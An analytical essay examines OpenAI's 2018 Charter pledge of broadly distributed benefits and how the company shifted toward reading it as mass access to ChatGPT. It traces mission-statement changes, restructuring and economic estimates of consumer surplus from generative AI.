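# OpenAI's pledge of broadly distributed benefits and its reading as mass access to ChatGPT

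## What did OpenAI promise in 2018?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in 2022. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, to which donors committed $1 billion. Its first co-chairs were Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who is now its chief executive. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business that grew out of the laboratory.

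In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles that is still on its website. The Charter opens with the company's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The principles follow under four headings, starting with "Broadly distributed benefits". OpenAI has since come to describe wide, cheap access to its products as a main way of keeping the promise under that heading (the broad-benefit pledge). Whether access can fulfil the pledge depends first on what OpenAI promised.

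### The wording of the pledge

The pledge is two short paragraphs long. OpenAI commits to use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" to make AGI work "for the benefit of all", and to avoid enabling uses of AI or AGI that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It declares that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity"; a fiduciary has a duty to act in another's interest. OpenAI expects to need a great deal of money, but promises to keep the interests of employees and stakeholders from compromising "broad benefit".

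The phrase "any influence we obtain" makes the commitment conditional. OpenAI promised to use whatever influence it gained for a certain end, but did not promise to build AGI or to have power over it. Its obligation therefore grows with the company, and is much larger for a leading developer than for a small laboratory that nobody listens to. Influence is also broader than ownership, since advice to governments, technical standards and published research can all affect how AGI comes into use. Elsewhere in the Charter OpenAI says it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome", so in principle it could succeed without any customers.

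The commitment's promise to use influence for everyone's benefit concerns AGI, while its promise to avoid harm and undue concentration of power covers "AI or AGI". On a strict reading, the power clause has applied since 2018, but the benefit clause does not apply to ChatGPT until its models count as AGI. A looser reading fits better with OpenAI's present emphasis on access. Under the heading "Technical leadership", the company wrote that it expected AI to have "broad societal impact before AGI" and wanted to lead in the areas closest to its mission. Cheap access to today's models could then count as an early part of the promised benefit.

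"For the benefit of all" is the demanding part. OpenAI promised to *ensure* a result, which is more than offering an opportunity. A product can be open to everyone and still leave many people no better off, because they don't need it, can't reach it, or lose something else as it spreads. The phrase also doesn't require everyone to use the technology, since patients benefit from a hospital scanner they never operate. And "all" could mean each person or humanity as a whole. If AGI doubled the world's income while a tenth of the population became poorer, humanity as a whole would be richer, but not everyone would have gained.

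"Unduly concentrate power" is even vaguer. "Unduly" implies that some concentration is acceptable, but OpenAI set no threshold. "Enabling uses" most naturally refers to what OpenAI's customers do, such as a government that might use AI to entrench itself. But OpenAI did not exempt itself, and a company that ran the world's most capable systems would hold considerable power however many people used them.

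The pledge's legal standing is mixed. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governs a firm within OpenAI's corporate structure, opens with a warning to investors that the duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which requires the business to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission and to report publicly on its progress at least once a year. The nonprofit's directors owe legal duties to the mission and to its "public beneficiaries". However, an obligation to publish a principle is weaker than an obligation to satisfy it, and the memorandum contains no test of whether benefits are broad.

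The pledge named no product, price, ownership share or voting right, and it gave no date or measure of benefit. OpenAI can hardly have had ChatGPT in mind, since it came four years later. When OpenAI applied for tax exemption in 2016, it told the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", as the Associated Press reported. The journalist Karen Hao, who covered the company in its early years, says in Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI* that a mission resting on such vague terms is "really vulnerable to ideological interpretation". Her complaint that AGI has no agreed definition is a little unfair, because the Charter does define it, but the complaint holds for "benefit", which the Charter leaves undefined.

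Remarks from the same year suggest that OpenAI's leaders had more than use of the technology in mind. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018), an interview two months after the Charter, Brockman said that the benefit of AI "shouldn't be locked up in any one entity". *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), an open letter in which legal scholars, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees opposed an earlier plan for the restructuring, quotes another of his statements from 2018. In it, Brockman asks who owns the technology, who gets it and where the dollars go, and answers, "We think it belongs to everyone." Altman, also in 2018, said that OpenAI had made the Charter public "so the public would hold us accountable". These remarks don't bind the company as a contract would, but they are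 good evidence that its leaders understood broad benefit at the time to include money and ownership.

### How evenness dropped out

OpenAI had made promises about distribution before the Charter, and they were stricter in one respect. Its founding post, *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), now reads that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In 2015 the line ended differently. Both MIT Technology Review, in *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), and Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, quoted it with the ending "as is possible safely". The founders therefore wanted to spread AI only as far as was safe.

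In that sentence, they wanted to spread AI itself. This is the best early support for the access reading, the view that putting capable AI products in as many hands as possible wholly or largely fulfills the pledge. But they had different means in mind. OpenAI wrote in the same post that it aimed "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders", that it would encourage its researchers to publish, and that it would share any patents with the world. Its certificate of incorporation, attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) in California, included a promise to open-source technology for the public benefit "when applicable". Anyone can build on published research and open code without an account and without depending, as ChatGPT users do, on OpenAI to keep a product running.

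By the following year, OpenAI's stated aim had become to distribute AI's *benefits*. American nonprofits must describe their mission in Form 990, an annual return they file with the IRS. In its return for 2016, reproduced on the website Civic Intelligence, OpenAI said it wanted to ensure that AI's benefits are "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". OpenAI repeated the phrase in its California registration in August 2017. It also used the phrase on its own mission page before the Charter, when it had 60 full-time staff. On that page, OpenAI applied the phrase to AGI specifically, pairing the building of safe AGI with the even distribution of its benefits.

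The Charter describes the benefits only as "broadly distributed", and benefits can be distributed broadly but very unevenly. Suppose a technology creates $1,000 of gains among 100 people, and 99 of them receive $1 each while the last receives $901. The gains are broad because everyone receives something, but one person receives about 90% of them.

OpenAI's tax returns kept the older standard for years afterwards. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the software developer Willison (2026) traced each edit to the mission statements in the returns from 2016 to 2024. He points out that these statements have legal weight, because the IRS can use them to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption.

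| Tax year | Main change in the mission statement | Standard for distributing benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Original text, including a wish to share plans and capabilities openly | "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" |
| 2018–2019 | OpenAI removes the sentence on openness | Same |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" | Same |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself build and deploy AI, where before it wanted to "help the world" build it | Same |
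| 2022–2023 | OpenAI adds that its AI "safely" benefits humanity | Same |
| 2024 | A single sentence replaces the whole text | None |

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, which Altman signed in November 2024, is the last to include the word "evenly". In the return for 2024, OpenAI shortened its mission statement to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". That return was signed on November 17, 2025, three weeks after the agreement with California.

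OpenAI says its words and approach changed "to serve the same goal", according to Gioino (2026) in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. The record partly supports this. The short sentence was not new in 2025, since it closely matches the mission in the Charter and, according to Hedley and colleagues, had been in OpenAI's articles of incorporation since April 2020. OpenAI used "evenly" when describing itself to the tax authority, the state of California and the public, but the word was never in the Charter or the original 2015 certificate. By dropping it from the tax return for 2024, the company gave up its last regular statement of a standard by which someone could call a broad distribution unfair.

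The accomplishments OpenAI listed in the same returns came to include products. For 2016, it listed research papers, a software toolkit and a conference it had organized. For 2020, it listed an application programming interface (API) that let approved developers build its GPT-3 language model into their own software. For 2023, it listed free language models in ChatGPT. In the return for 2024, which omits the word "evenly", it presented a free model called o1-mini as part of a continuing commitment to make AI's benefit "widely available and broadly beneficial".

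### What "benefits all of humanity" could require

With no definition in the Charter, the promise to benefit everyone could set at least four different tests:

- Everyone ends up better off than they would have been without AGI.
- Everyone can use AGI.
- Everyone gets a fair share of the gains from AGI.
- Everyone has a say in how AGI is built and run.

Being better off is the test closest to the ordinary meaning of "benefits", but it is the hardest to check because it requires a comparison with a world that did not happen. If a translator loses her clients to a chatbot and gets free use of the same chatbot, whether she has benefited depends on the loss and the gain together. Use is far easier to observe, since a company can count accounts, which may partly explain its appeal as a measure. Judging whether people got a fair share requires a theory of fairness as well as a record of who received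 what, and people disagree about whether fair means equal, proportionate to contribution, or enough to make up for losses. Having a say concerns how a decision is made, so someone can have a say, lose the vote, and have no complaint about the process.

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) drew similar distinctions in *Democratising AI*. They examined what AI companies meant by "democratizing" the technology and found four meanings. Democratizing *use* means making AI easier for a wide range of people to use. Democratizing *development* means helping more people design and build it, for example by sharing models or computing power. Democratizing *profits* means spreading the value that goes to the organizations controlling AI, through taxes, philanthropy or binding commitments to donate. Democratizing *governance* means spreading influence over decisions about how people use, develop and share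 AI, through legislatures, citizens' assemblies or other processes.

Use, profits and governance correspond to three of the tests above. Development overlaps with use and governance, because it is a deeper kind of use and gives outsiders some control when they can modify a model themselves. The typology has no separate entry for being better off, because all four kinds of distribution are supposed to make people better off.

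Seger and colleagues stress that the four can conflict. Their example is an AI drug-discovery tool. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from operating it, and someone could use it to find new toxins for chemical weapons. A licensed group might therefore run the tool while the resulting medicines go to anyone who needs them. This would spread the benefits broadly while restricting access, and a public with a real say might well choose it. For this reason Seger and colleagues put governance above the other three. If a speaker means only "make available to everyone", they suggest the plainer term "broad accessibility".

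OpenAI is far from alone in emphasizing use. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) reports how research papers in machine learning and language processing use the word "democratization". Of those papers, 75% stated no goal for the democratization they described, and 59% did not explain what would bring it about. The stated goals were mainly more access and more use, particularly for people without expertise. Some scholars think this misunderstands the concept. In *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), Ovadya, Redman and colleagues argue that democratizing AI in any effective sense requires governing it democratically.

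That argument does not apply directly to the Charter. It depends on the meaning of "democracy", but in 2018 OpenAI promised benefit, which people can receive from institutions they have no vote in. A defender of the access reading can fairly say that people don't need a seat on a vaccine maker's board to be protected by the vaccine. The Charter's clause against undue concentration of power weakens this reply, because it raises the question of who decides even if "benefit" does not. Altman's later language also weakens it. Seger and colleagues quote him as wanting the "benefits of, access to, and governance of AGI" to be "widely and fairly shared". Access is one of three items he lists, and he wants them shared fairly as well as widely.

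A free medical assistant could pass some of these tests and fail others. Anyone with a phone could describe symptoms to it and get advice as good as a doctor's, while a dozen shareholders kept all the profit it earned from advertising and from sales to hospitals. It would pass the test of use, and very probably the test of making people better off, especially in places with few doctors. It would fail the test of a fair share on almost any account of fairness, and its users would have no say when the owners changed the price, narrowed the advice or sold the company. Two people could agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether the promise was kept, if one took it to be about health and convenience and the other took it to be about wealth or power.

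This disagreement involves three things that a company can distribute separately. *Use* is the ability to put AI to work for one's own purposes. *Ownership* is a claim on the wealth AI makes, whether through shares, a public fund or a tax. *Control* is a say in how AI is built and run, including the power to stop something. OpenAI can distribute use on its own by paying to run its servers. Distributing ownership would take money from people who now have a claim to it, and distributing control would bind the company to decisions it might not like.

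## How did broad benefit come to mean wide access?

In the year after it published the Charter, OpenAI kept its best language model from the public and planned to share the gains from AGI mainly through ownership. Over the next several years, its emphasis shifted from ownership to use as it began to sell its models, found an enormous audience for ChatGPT and needed far more money than it had expected.

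### From GPT-2 to a commercial product

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of internet text. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), OpenAI announced that it would not release the trained model, because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It released a much smaller version instead. It quoted the warning in its Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

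OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a version that had 117 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), followed by one with 345 million in May and reaching the full 1.5 billion in November. It wanted to give people time between releases to assess the models and discuss their effects on society. By November, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Throughout, the company treated wide release mainly as a risk to manage.

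OpenAI's plan for sharing the gains was to give the public a share of the money through its nonprofit. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a company under the nonprofit's control that would raise billions of dollars for computing power and staff. Investors could earn a return up to a cap, set at 100 times their investment for the first round, and everything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI called this a first step toward ensuring that "most of the value (monetary or otherwise)" it created would benefit everyone. It intended to focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI before working out how to earn a return.

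Fifteen months later OpenAI had a product, the API for its GPT-3 models. OpenAI (2020) said that selling products would help fund its mission, and that working with customers would show what problems arise when people use powerful AI in the real world. The company had eventually published GPT-2, but it gave three reasons for not publishing the new models. Sales would pay for research, few organizations besides large companies could afford to run such big models, and OpenAI could cut off an abusive customer but could not recall a published model.

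The point about cost is an early form of the access reading. By running GPT-3 on its own servers, OpenAI could offer it to small businesses that could not afford to run it themselves. But access was narrow, because the API opened as a private trial and OpenAI reviewed each app built on it before it could go live. The company promised to "broaden access over time", but it justified the product mainly by the income and experience it would bring OpenAI, and did not describe people's use of it as fulfilling the mission.

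### ChatGPT and three separate promises

ChatGPT began just as modestly. OpenAI (2022) said it was introducing the chatbot on November 30, 2022, "to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses". Use was free "during the research preview", which left the company room to charge later. OpenAI listed the chatbot's faults, including wrong answers that sounded plausible, and ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits for useful feedback. It described the launch as the latest step in its "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successively stronger systems and learning from each, and did not mention AGI or its mission.

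Three months later, with ChatGPT already famous, Altman set out the company's broader thinking in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). He wrote that he wanted the benefits of, access to and governance of AGI to be "widely and fairly shared". Later in the essay he again listed the three separately, hoping for a global conversation about how to govern AI systems, how to distribute the benefits they generate and how to share access to them.

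OpenAI planned to provide access by putting models in its API and open-sourcing some of them. For sharing the benefits, it pointed to the cap on investors' returns, which it described partly as "a way to share the benefits with society", and to the nonprofit's power to sponsor a very large experiment in universal basic income (regular, unconditional payments to everyone). For governance, it proposed independent audits, public consultation on major decisions, and government insight into the largest training runs.

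Altman wrote that "democratized access" would lead to more research, more decentralized power and more benefits. In 2023, though, this was one argument among several, and it came with the condition that OpenAI would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the dangers of releasing new systems came to outweigh the advantages.

### Free tools enter the mission

The claim that free tools are part of the mission itself came in May 2024, when OpenAI announced its new flagship model, GPT-4o, and began offering it to free users. Altman wrote in his blog post *GPT-4o* that "a key part of our mission" was to put very capable AI tools in people's hands for free or at a great price. In *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users*, OpenAI wrote that its mission "includes making advanced AI tools available to as many people as possible". More than a hundred million people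 were using ChatGPT each week. Free users could send GPT-4o a limited number of messages before ChatGPT switched them to the older GPT-3.5.

Altman openly acknowledged that he had changed his mind. OpenAI's "initial conception", he wrote, had been to create AI and then use it to create benefits for the world, but now it looked as if OpenAI would create the AI and "other people will use it to create all sorts of amazing things". This moved the work of producing benefits from OpenAI to its users. A laboratory that had built AGI would still have had to cure diseases or share out money under the first conception, but under the second it has done much of its part once people have the tool. Altman added that OpenAI was "a business", whose paying customers would help it provide free service to what he hoped would be billions of people.

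Altman did not think that wide benefit would follow automatically. In a February 2025 essay, quoted in Kowatek's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits that AI's benefits may not be widely distributed* (2025), he wrote that technological progress usually improves health and prosperity on average but does not by itself increase equality, and that the balance of power between capital and labor "could easily get messed up". As one remedy, he suggested a "compute budget" (compute is the processing power that AI runs on) to let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. He was proposing to address a problem about wealth by increasing people's use of AI.

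Altman made his fullest statement in a May 2025 letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published with its revised restructuring plan. He recalled that the founders "did not contemplate products" when they were wondering what to research. He wrote that many people could imagine only an "oracle" that told scientists and presidents what to do, and that many around OpenAI thought AI should stay in the hands of a few trusted people. Now the company saw a way for AGI to "directly empower everyone". He described people using ChatGPT for scientific work, health problems and advice, and called the service one of the "most direct fulfillments of our mission" that the company could imagine. In an earlier announcement, reported in Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces Leadership Update*, he had written more cautiously that real-world use "helps begin to deliver on" the mission.

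Altman went further when he explained why OpenAI needed a new structure, which would replace the cap on investors' profits with ordinary shares. He said the company had to raise enough money to make its services "broadly available to all of humanity", which would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps trillions. He called this "the best way for us to fulfill our mission". Access was now OpenAI's main method of pursuing that mission.

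The letter's history is selective. Altman described a choice between an oracle for the few and tools for everyone, but he left out the plan OpenAI published in 2019, in which a nonprofit would collect most of the wealth from AGI on the public's behalf. That plan did not depend on whether people used AI themselves. He also left out the 2015 founding post, in which OpenAI already wanted AI to be an extension of individual wills. The letter did cover more than ChatGPT. Altman promised to open-source very capable models, let users make decisions about ChatGPT's behavior, and give the nonprofit a large shareholding to fund work in health, education and science.

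### A right to use AI

That August, OpenAI's head of policy presented access to AI, until then a company goal, as something society should guarantee. In *To get AI right, it should be a right*, Lehane (2025) compared AI to electricity and clean water and argued that nobody should be "locked out of modern life" for lack of money. He wrote that most people who used OpenAI's products did so through free tiers, and that this was "deliberate and part of our commitment to access".

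Lehane's "Right to AI" covered "useful, free AI tools" but not "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems", so a basic chatbot could fully satisfy it even while a company or government used something much stronger. The right also went beyond free accounts. Lehane wanted safety testing, AI lessons in schools, competition between providers, and an easy way for people to take their data to a rival service. None of this would give people a claim on AI companies' profits or a vote on what the companies build. He proposed the right as a guide for policymakers and did not spell out what OpenAI would owe to someone who lacked access.

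Altman used similar language in a post called *Abundant Intelligence*. According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Aims to Make AI the New Internet*, he predicted that access to AI would drive the economy and described such access as "maybe eventually something we consider a fundamental human right". The post was about the enormous investment in chips and data centers he thought this access would need.

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, put forward in April 2026, includes the "Right to AI" as one of its twenty proposals. The others include a public wealth fund, taxes that fall more heavily on capital, a formal say for workers in how employers use AI, and representative public participation in designing AI systems. OpenAI described all twenty as "early and exploratory".

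### The principles and the plan of 2026

On April 26 of the same month, Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, the closest thing to a new Charter. He listed five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He opened with a choice between a future in which a few companies control superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and one in which power is decentralized among people. He wrote that OpenAI's goal was to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible".

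He had made the same point on his blog earlier in April, writing that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution is to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring (quoted in Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*).

*Our principles* is about twice as long as the Charter, but it mentions AGI far less often and leaves out several of the Charter's firmest commitments.

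| | The Charter (2018) | *Our principles* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of "AGI" | 12 | 2 |
| How benefits reach people | Unspecified; OpenAI will use "any influence" it obtains | Wide access, with "new economic models" that governments may need to consider |
| Concentrated power | OpenAI will avoid enabling uses that "unduly concentrate power" | OpenAI will resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few" |
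| Who decides | No promise of a public say | Democratic processes, and "not just" AI labs |
| Duty | A "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity | No fiduciary duty |
| If a rival gets close to AGI first | OpenAI will stop competing and help, if the rival is safety-conscious | OpenAI expects periods of working with governments and other developers before it proceeds |
| Changes of principle | The Charter will guide OpenAI throughout AGI's development | OpenAI will update its positions and be open about when, how and why |

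The newer text goes further than the Charter on distribution in some ways. The Charter did not promise democratic decisions, whereas Altman now wrote that "in addition to giving everyone access to AI", society needs to make key decisions about it democratically and on egalitarian principles. He also accepted that prosperity might not spread without new economic arrangements. But he was much more definite about what OpenAI would contribute (products, data centers and lower costs) than about who would make the democratic decisions or how they would bind the company.

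The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business decisions* points to another omission, a market of many competing providers. Altman instead offered end users equipped with AI as the alternative to concentrated power, so OpenAI could remain a central supplier and still describe itself as decentralizing. The criticism is sound for *Our principles*, but less so for OpenAI's statements taken together, because Lehane had asked for competition and easy switching a few months earlier.

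Six weeks later Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a plan, *Built for broad benefit* (2026), that divided the company's history into three phases. OpenAI first did research toward AGI, then became a product company that deployed its systems and learned from how people used them. In the third phase, which was just beginning, its main task was to make advanced AI so plentiful, cheap, safe and simple to use that any person or organization could benefit from it.

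Altman and Pachocki gave OpenAI three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy while working to see that people share the gains widely, and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". They did not define a personal AGI, but under the Charter's definition of AGI, it would outperform its owner at most economically valuable work, which is far more than a chatbot that helps with a medical bill can do. If such systems became common, many people would have less work to sell, and who earned the money would matter at least as much as who had an account. Altman and Pachocki partly recognized this when they wrote that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity from AI, although that wording does not guarantee anyone a share.

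Elsewhere, the plan extends well beyond products. It says that "access matters" for distributing power broadly, as do privacy, open ecosystems and public oversight. It rejects a future in which a few institutions control most of the capability and "most of the upside". It also calls for an international organization that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary.

OpenAI had earlier dropped "evenly" from its mission statement, and Altman and Pachocki also left the word out when they wrote of distributing AI's benefits "as widely as possible". The plan's title also appears in two versions. ThePrint's *What are Sam Altman's current plans for 'phase 3' of OpenAI?* gives it as "Built to benefit everyone", while OpenAI's site now has "Built for broad benefit". "Broad" is an easier standard to meet than "everyone", but a title is weak evidence, especially when the text still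 includes the goal of a personal AGI for everyone.

OpenAI itself gave the clearest statement that broad benefit requires more than wide access. On August 17, 2026, it announced grants to 14 outside projects in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). After reporting that a billion people used ChatGPT, the company wrote that broad access was "only part of the equation". It said that whether AI serves the many would also depend on how societies choose to deploy it and distribute its benefits, and that technology companies should not make those choices alone. One funded project, at the European Centre for International Political Economy, will compare employee ownership, social wealth funds and other ways for people to own productive assets.

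This concession rules out the strongest version of the access reading, in which the pledge requires only giving people AI. The money behind it was small, at $1 million in funding and up to $1 million in API credits across all 14 projects, compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that Altman had said it would cost to make OpenAI's services available to everyone. The habit of equating reach with benefit also continued. Three weeks later Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in *The Work Now Within Reach* that the company is built to turn research into "broad benefit", and immediately went on to describe its "broad reach" among consumers and businesses.

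### Why the emphasis changed

Altman's own explanation is that demand surprised the company, and there is good evidence that it did. According to reporting quoted on Willison's blog (2023), some employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days. In his May 2025 letter, Altman wrote that the founders "had no idea" the world would look like this, and that OpenAI could not supply nearly as much AI as people wanted. Seeing millions of people find uses for its experiment taught OpenAI something real about where benefits might come from.

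Demand for ChatGPT explains less about the mission. ChatGPT was already very popular in February 2023, when Altman still listed benefits, access and governance separately and had a different means for each. He first called free tools a key part of the mission 15 months later. Popularity is also evidence of what people want from a product, and OpenAI could have responded by expanding ChatGPT without changing its plan for the profits.

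Commercial need has the longest documentary record, mostly in OpenAI's own words. In its Charter, OpenAI already anticipated needing substantial resources. Funding was the first reason the company gave for selling a product in 2020. In December 2024, OpenAI's directors argued for a new structure, saying that the company again needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors at this scale "need conventional equity" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Five months later, Altman gave universal access as the reason the company needed the money. In *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar wrote that abundance was built into both the mission and "the economic engine that drives our business", in which wider adoption pays for better models, which attract more users.

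The free tier shows how the two motives have merged. In May 2024 Altman said he was proud to offer the best model in the world "without ads or anything like that". By September 2026 Friar was describing "free access, supported by advertising" as a way for people to find out where AI is useful before some of them spend more. Free accounts still benefit people who pay nothing, but they also provide OpenAI with an audience for advertisers and with future subscribers.

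The timing of OpenAI's statements lends some support to a commercial explanation. OpenAI made its strongest statements about access when it launched a free model, when it restructured, and when it filed to sell shares to the public, as ThePrint reported of the June 2026 plan. But companies tend to explain themselves when they have news, so the timing alone proves little. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) suggests that the stand against concentrated power may also be a response to political pressure and looming regulation. OpenAI has suggested heavier taxes on capital, which would cost its own shareholders money and so counts against a purely commercial explanation. But suggesting a tax for governments to consider commits OpenAI to little, and the company has meanwhile removed the one mechanism that would have limited those shareholders' returns.

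OpenAI's changed view of how AGI will arrive explains why today's products should count toward a promise about AGI, which demand and money do not explain. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI wrote that it used to see AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If AGI came in a single moment, a developer could only prepare for it, treat current models with great caution, and decide afterward how to share the results. If it comes gradually, people begin to benefit early, and the developer learns from each release how to make the next one safe. OpenAI listed putting "the benefits of AI into people's hands" among its reasons for iterative deployment.

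OpenAI's behavior in 2019 fits the older view. It withheld GPT-2 out of caution that Altman called "misplaced" in *Our principles*, and it put off the question of earning a return until after AGI. But OpenAI never held the older view completely, since the Charter already predicted "broad societal impact before AGI". Altman held the newer view by February 2023, when he wrote that a gradual transition would be better than a sudden one, but he still wanted the benefits shared separately from access. Believing that AGI will come gradually is a reason to release products early, but not to let investors keep more of the profit.

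In the May 2025 letter, Altman also wrote that the profit cap had made sense when it seemed there might be one dominant AGI effort, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Such competition could weaken the case for one nonprofit collecting humanity's share, but it would still be unclear how humanity would get its share instead.

Commercial need therefore seems the best explanation for OpenAI's move away from sharing its own profits, the part of the change that matters most to the pledge. Investors wanted uncapped returns, which OpenAI could offer while still promising wide access. ChatGPT's unexpected success and the view that AGI would arrive gradually probably explain why OpenAI's leaders could sincerely come to read the pledge as a promise of access. Public statements can't establish how much each motive mattered to the people who wrote them.

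### Is "reinterpretation" a fair word?

OpenAI has never withdrawn the Charter, which its agreement with California obliges it to publish. Desmarais is right that Altman left the commitment to step aside for a safer rival out of *Our principles*, but he did not repeal it, so she goes too far in writing that OpenAI will no longer step aside. The company now has two public sets of principles. In the newer one, Altman promised to be transparent about changes, but he did not mention the Charter or explain how the two fit together.

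OpenAI has described access sometimes as a method and sometimes as part of what it promised. Altman has called it the best way to fulfill the mission, but he has also called free tools "a key part of our mission" and ChatGPT one of the mission's "most direct fulfillments". These last two descriptions weaken a good defense the company could otherwise make, that it has changed only its methods. In 2019 it warned that it "may update our implementation as the world changes" while remaining committed to the mission, and the Charter named no method for distributing benefits that a later policy could contradict.

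OpenAI had interpreted its pledge before. In 2019 it told the public that most of the value it created should benefit everyone through the nonprofit, and in 2023 it said that benefits, access and governance were separate things to share. "Reinterpretation" is a fair term because OpenAI's reading changed while the Charter's words stayed the same. "Abandonment" would be too strong, since the company still asks for democratic decisions and new economic models and has said publicly that access is not enough. It has mostly reinterpreted its own share of the work, which is now to supply the tools and pay for some research into the rest, while governments work out how to divide the wealth.

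## Why does OpenAI think access shares the benefits?

The arguments for the access reading could be sound, whatever drew OpenAI to it, and a reader can accept any one of them without the others. The economic argument is that users of a new technology usually gain far more from it than the companies that sell it. OpenAI's leaders also argue that capable users disperse power, that releasing AI gradually makes it safer, and that AI will improve ordinary life as electricity did.

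### Who keeps the value of a technology?

Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Suppose a chatbot has three users. A student uses the free version and would pay up to $5 a month for it, so her surplus is $5. A teacher pays $20 a month for a subscription worth $30 to him, so his surplus is $10. A programmer pays the same $20 for something worth $300 to her, so her surplus is $280. The company collects $40 a month, and its users' combined surplus is $295.

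Innovators have usually kept only a small part of the value they created. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business kept only about 3% of the gains from new technology as profit in the second half of the twentieth century, while the rest went into lower prices, according to *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026) by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues. Prices fall toward cost as competitors copy good ideas and patents run out.

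If AI follows the same pattern, OpenAI could become one of the richest companies in history and still pass on nearly all of the value. But Nordhaus's figure is an average for a whole economy, in which most innovators faced imitators, so it is a poor guide to a company that reached AGI well before anyone else and could stay ahead. A small share can also be a large amount, since 3% of $10 trillion a year would be $300 billion.

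Generative AI seems to fit the pattern so far. In August 2025 Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in the Wall Street Journal that Americans had gained about $97 billion in consumer surplus from it in 2024. Four of the main companies selling it had about $7 billion in US revenue, according to the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

The economists couldn't calculate this number from prices, because most people pay nothing. Instead, they ran an online choice experiment that asked each AI user whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for one randomly chosen sum of money. The share of people who refuse each sum gives a demand curve, and the area under that curve is the average value of a month's access. Anyone who gives up a subscription also stops paying for it, so this value already excludes the subscription price. In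 *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, Collis multiplies 82.3 million American users by $98 a month and by 12 months to get $97 billion.

The 2024 figure may be too high. Collis dates the survey to the end of 2024, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues report the same $98 average for July 2025. A smaller survey they ran in December 2024 produced a median of 52 cents. They repeated the experiment in March 2026 with 1,908 users and offers from $1 to $500.

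| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of a month's access | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. The average value per user had fallen slightly since March, and the growth came from new users.

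For a promise of *broad* benefit, the gap between the average and the median matters more than the totals. In the three-person example, the average surplus is also about $98, yet two of the three users gain $10 or less. The real distribution is lopsided too. In Collis's figures, 44% of users would give up every AI tool for a month for $1, while 12% of users in the March 2026 survey turned down even $500. If each of that 12% is counted at $500, the cap the researchers used, they contribute $60 to the average of $124.50, so about an eighth of users account for nearly half of the measured surplus.

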